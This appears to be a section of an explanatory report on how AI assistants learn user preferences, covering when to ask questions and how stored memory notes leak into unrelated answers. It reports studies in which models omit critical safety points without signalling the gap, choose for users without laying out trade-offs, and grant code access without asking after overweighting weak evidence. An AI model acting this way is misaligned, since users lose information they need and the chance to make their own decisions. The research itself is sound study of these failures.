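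The model assumes that users know what each video is worth to them and that the system correctly works out how different users behave. It also shows that such buttons have a limit, because the system responds to them only as a sign that a user will really watch less of the tempting content. If she presses "not interested" and then watches every tempting video anyway, a system designed only to maximize viewing time has no reason to change. A preference learner meant to serve her should give the deliberate click more weight than the minutes she watches, but a company has to decide to build it that way.

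### Spending a limited number of questions

Even an assistant that weighs the evidence well will sometimes be unsure and have to decide whether to interrupt the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Value of Information* that an agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the cognitive burden on the user. The idea goes back to decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

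In its simplest form, the expected gain is the loss from a mistake multiplied by the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong. Suppose the assistant has four decisions to make for the developer today.

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Chance the guess is wrong | Expected loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a new service read a client's code | $500 | 10% | $50 |
| Delete an old backup | $1,000 | 2% | $20 |
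| Pick a time for a meeting | $15 | 20% | $3 |
| Choose the layout of a report | $2 | 50% | $1 |

If the only cost of a question were $2 of her time and concentration, the assistant should ask about everything except the layout. But each question also makes her less likely to consider the others. Suppose it lowers the value of every later question that day by 5%. Asking about the meeting first would then cost $2 plus 5% of the $70 that the two important questions are worth, or $5.50 in all. The meeting question is worth only $3, so the assistant should pick a time itself. Asking about the client's code costs $2 plus 5% of the $20 backup question, or $3 in all, which is far less than the answer is worth.

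An assistant that asked whenever it was more than 15% unsure would instead bother her about the meeting and the layout, and decide about the code and the backup without her.

In practice, some questions burden people more than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds one penalty for questions that are hard to read and another for questions of little expected use. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent searches for an answer itself, that person is free to help with the other tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their work.

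An agent can also be too reluctant to ask. *LHAW* (2026) removed necessary details from long tasks and told an agent what kind of user it had. The agent gained more from each question when the user was a busy executive, whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, than when the user was a supervisor. But it reached only 56% of the tasks' checkpoints with the executive, compared with 64.9% with the supervisor.

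The least reliable part of the calculation is the chance that the guess is wrong, because the assistant estimates it from the same behaviour whose meaning is in doubt. Suppose the developer has clicked "allow" on 200 earlier requests. If the assistant counts these as 200 considered decisions, it might put the chance of a mistake about the client's code at 0.5% instead of 10%. The expected loss then falls to $2.50, which is less than the $3 cost of asking, so the assistant grants access without asking. Overvaluing weak evidence therefore makes the guess worse and also removes the question that would have corrected it.

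### One preference applied everywhere

A user's answer can also do harm if the assistant applies it far beyond the question. Many assistants keep notes about their users and consult those notes in every later conversation. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether stored facts affect responses in unrelated areas, which it calls cross-domain leakage.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured what happens when the stored fact is a preference for short answers. One model wrote the 100 scenarios, another checked them, and Cahyono then reviewed them. In each, someone asks an everyday question about something like health, money or safety, and a good answer has to include two or three critical points. Five models answered with and without the note "Prefers short, simple answers" in their memory. In 20 scenarios, the right answer depends on the person's priorities, so the assistant should lay out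 the trade-off.

| Model | Answers missing a critical point, without the note | The same, with the note | Answers that chose for the person without the trade-off, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

The models almost never chose for the person unless the note was included. When it was, Gemini told a parent of two young children to take the train to Edinburgh instead of flying, without explaining what the choice involved. Between 78% and 96% of the answers that left out a critical point gave no sign that anything was missing, so the user would have had no reason to ask for more.

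The note may have been accurate, since someone who likes short answers probably wants them most of the time. But she hasn't said whether she would give up a safety warning to get one. The models treated a preference about style as a preference about what she needed to know.

Weaker evidence had a similar effect. In some runs, a user asking for help with a chore, such as organising a garage, mentioned that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually saved this as a general trait. Four of the five then left critical points out of unrelated answers 5 to 14 percentage points more often than they did with no such memory. Some of that increase came simply from having had an earlier conversation, and only DeepSeek's increase was clear once Cahyono accounted for this.

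With a one-line instruction never to leave out important information, the models admitted most of the gaps but still left out much of the content. A better method was to have the model list what the person must know before it looked at the notes about them, and then write the short answer around that list. In a harder version of the test, this cut the share of DeepSeek's answers with a critical omission from 47% to 19%.

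The study doesn't show that anyone would be harmed. When a model played the user and made a plan from each answer, bad plans were about as common with the note as without it, perhaps because the model already had the information the answers left out. The five models tested were also inexpensive, and no experts checked the scenarios. But a similar preference planted in a web page barely affected two of the models, which suggests that developers can control what an assistant stores and how far it applies what it has stored.

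Cahyono recommends that assistants keep the source of each note and let users see it. Assistants should also record each note's scope. If the developer asks for shorter summaries of her test results, the assistant should store a request about test summaries, with the date and her own words. A note that she "prefers short answers" would also apply when she asks whether a new service may read her client's code.
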